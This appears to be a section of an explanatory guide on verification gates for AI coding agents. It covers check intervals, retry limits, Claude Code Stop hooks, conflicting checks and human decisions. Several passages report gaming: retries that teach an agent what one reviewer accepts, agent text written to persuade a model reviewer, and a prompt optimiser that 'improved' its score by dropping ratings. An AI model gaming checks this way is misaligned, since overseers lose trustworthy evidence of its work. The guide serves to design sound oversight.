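Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derive the best interval between checks when a failed check sends the agent back to the last verified state. A simple version shows the trade-off. Suppose each step costs s and goes wrong with probability p, and a check that costs v runs after every k steps. If the check is always right, the average cost per verified step is

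(s + v/k) ÷ (1 − p)ᵏ

Checking less often reduces the checking cost per step, v/k, but each mistake then destroys more work. If a step costs 10 cents and 1 percent of steps go wrong, a 5-cent check should run after every 7 steps and a 4-dollar check after every 46. When Zhao and colleagues tested their own forecasts on GPT-6 Astra, the forecasts identified the best interval at every price they tried.

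### Retry limits

When a gate rejects work, the agent usually tries again. The new version may be correct, or it may be defective and still pass the gates. Suppose a task is beyond the agent, so every attempt is defective. In the invented example, each attempt has a 21 percent chance of passing all three gates (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6). If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 51 percent after three attempts and 85 percent after eight.

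More attempts don't make a pass more trustworthy either. If each new attempt has the original 20 percent chance of being defective, work that passes has a 6.0 percent chance of a defect, however many attempts it took. With one attempt per task, the gates accept defective work on 42 of 1,000 tasks. If the agent repeats each task until something passes, this rises to 60, because the gates eventually accept something for every task.

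*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found this limit in experiments with short programming problems. Weaker models wrote more faulty programs that passed the tests, and no number of attempts could make them as accurate as a sufficiently strong model's first answer. When the researchers counted the harm from these faulty programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

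Retries can also teach the agent what a particular reviewer will accept. Wahi's system allows three attempts, then abandons the change and restores the last working version. The model that writes the changes remembers earlier objections, so Wahi warns that a version accepted on the third attempt may be better or may only suit that reviewer. Sion and April also stopped after three rounds, and their framework's final report lists any requirement that still fails as a failure.

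If a user has corrected Claude Code more than twice on the same problem, Anthropic advises starting a new session with a better request that includes what the user has learned. GitLab recommends asking why the check failed. If the agent lacked information, such as the words "or more", the user should supply it straight away. If the agent can't do the work, a person should keep checking that kind of task until models improve.

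Claude Code can enforce a check with a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish its turn and can make it continue. The hook doesn't guarantee that the check will pass, because Claude Code overrides it after it has blocked the agent from stopping eight times in a row with no tool use in between. The turn then ends with a warning, and the work may still be defective. Users can raise this limit. Anthropic's sample script lets the agent stop sooner, after the hook has made it continue once.

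A hook can also let work through by mistake. In Claude Code, exit code 2 blocks an action, but most other error codes normally don't. The test runner pytest returns 1 when a test fails, so the hook has to convert it:

```
python -m pytest >&2 || exit 2
```

`>&2` sends the test results to standard error, which Claude Code passes to the agent. Anthropic's `onFailure` setting blocks the action if the hook itself fails. Even with both precautions, the end of the agent's turn doesn't show that the tests passed, so the build server should run them again before anyone merges the work.

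### When checks disagree

**If a test fails but the model reviewer approves**, the failure should stand. In Wahi's system, a model's approval never overrides a mechanical rejection, because the model sees text that may have been written to persuade it. If the agent disputes the test, the work should wait until a person settles the dispute.

If the tests pass but the reviewer objects, the shop should ask the reviewer for an input that shows the problem and try it. If the reviewer can't give one, the objection may still be sound. For example, it might concern the program's design, which an engineer has to judge. A majority vote among several models is a poor substitute for trying the input or asking an engineer, since the models may all be making the same mistake.

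The records can also conflict with a new run, for example when the agent's log shows three passes but the tests fail on a clean machine. The checker should then rule out a flaky test or a missing package before blaming the agent.

**When a check produces no verdict,** the gate should record the result as unknown and stop. One of Wahi's early prototypes used a default rating instead. The prototype was meant to improve the instructions for a model that rated code from 1 to 5, and one proposed change replaced those instructions with a placeholder. The model's replies no longer contained ratings, so the software gave everything a 3. These 3s happened to be closer to the reference ratings on average than the model's earlier ratings, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system adopted the placeholder as an improvement.

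Sometimes a gate conflicts with the agent's instructions. In Wahi's system, the instructions let the models make up to four edits and add up to three examples at a time, but the gate rejected anything over two edits or one example. An agent could therefore follow its instructions and still fail. Generating the instructions and the gate's limits from the same file would prevent this.

### Decisions that need a person

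A person should decide any case that the requirement leaves open, even if two models agree on an answer. A person should also make the decision if the agent has used up its attempts, if a dispute is about what the requirement means, or if a defect could cause serious, irreversible harm.

Some technical questions also need a person. Cloudflare says its AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change suits a system's overall design, whether other systems depend on what it changes, and whether simultaneous operations might interfere with each other. SE-ML adds that a person shouldn't accept a nontrivial change without further review if they can't explain how the code works.

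Sion and April propose giving the person who decides a report that lists, for each requirement, whether the checks verified it, partly verified it, found a violation or didn't cover it. For the refund function, it would include the result at 500 dollars, any test that the agent disputes, and a note that nobody tested what happens when two refunds arrive at once. The report has no overall score, because no research shows how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number.

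A person may also have good reason to overrule a gate, for instance to release an urgent repair while the model provider is down. Cloudflare's engineers can do this by writing "break glass" in a comment, which forces an approval and leaves a record. In the first month, they used it on 288 of 48,095 proposed changes, or 0.6 percent. If this share rises, a team should find out whether its gates are raising too many false alarms or its engineers are rushing.
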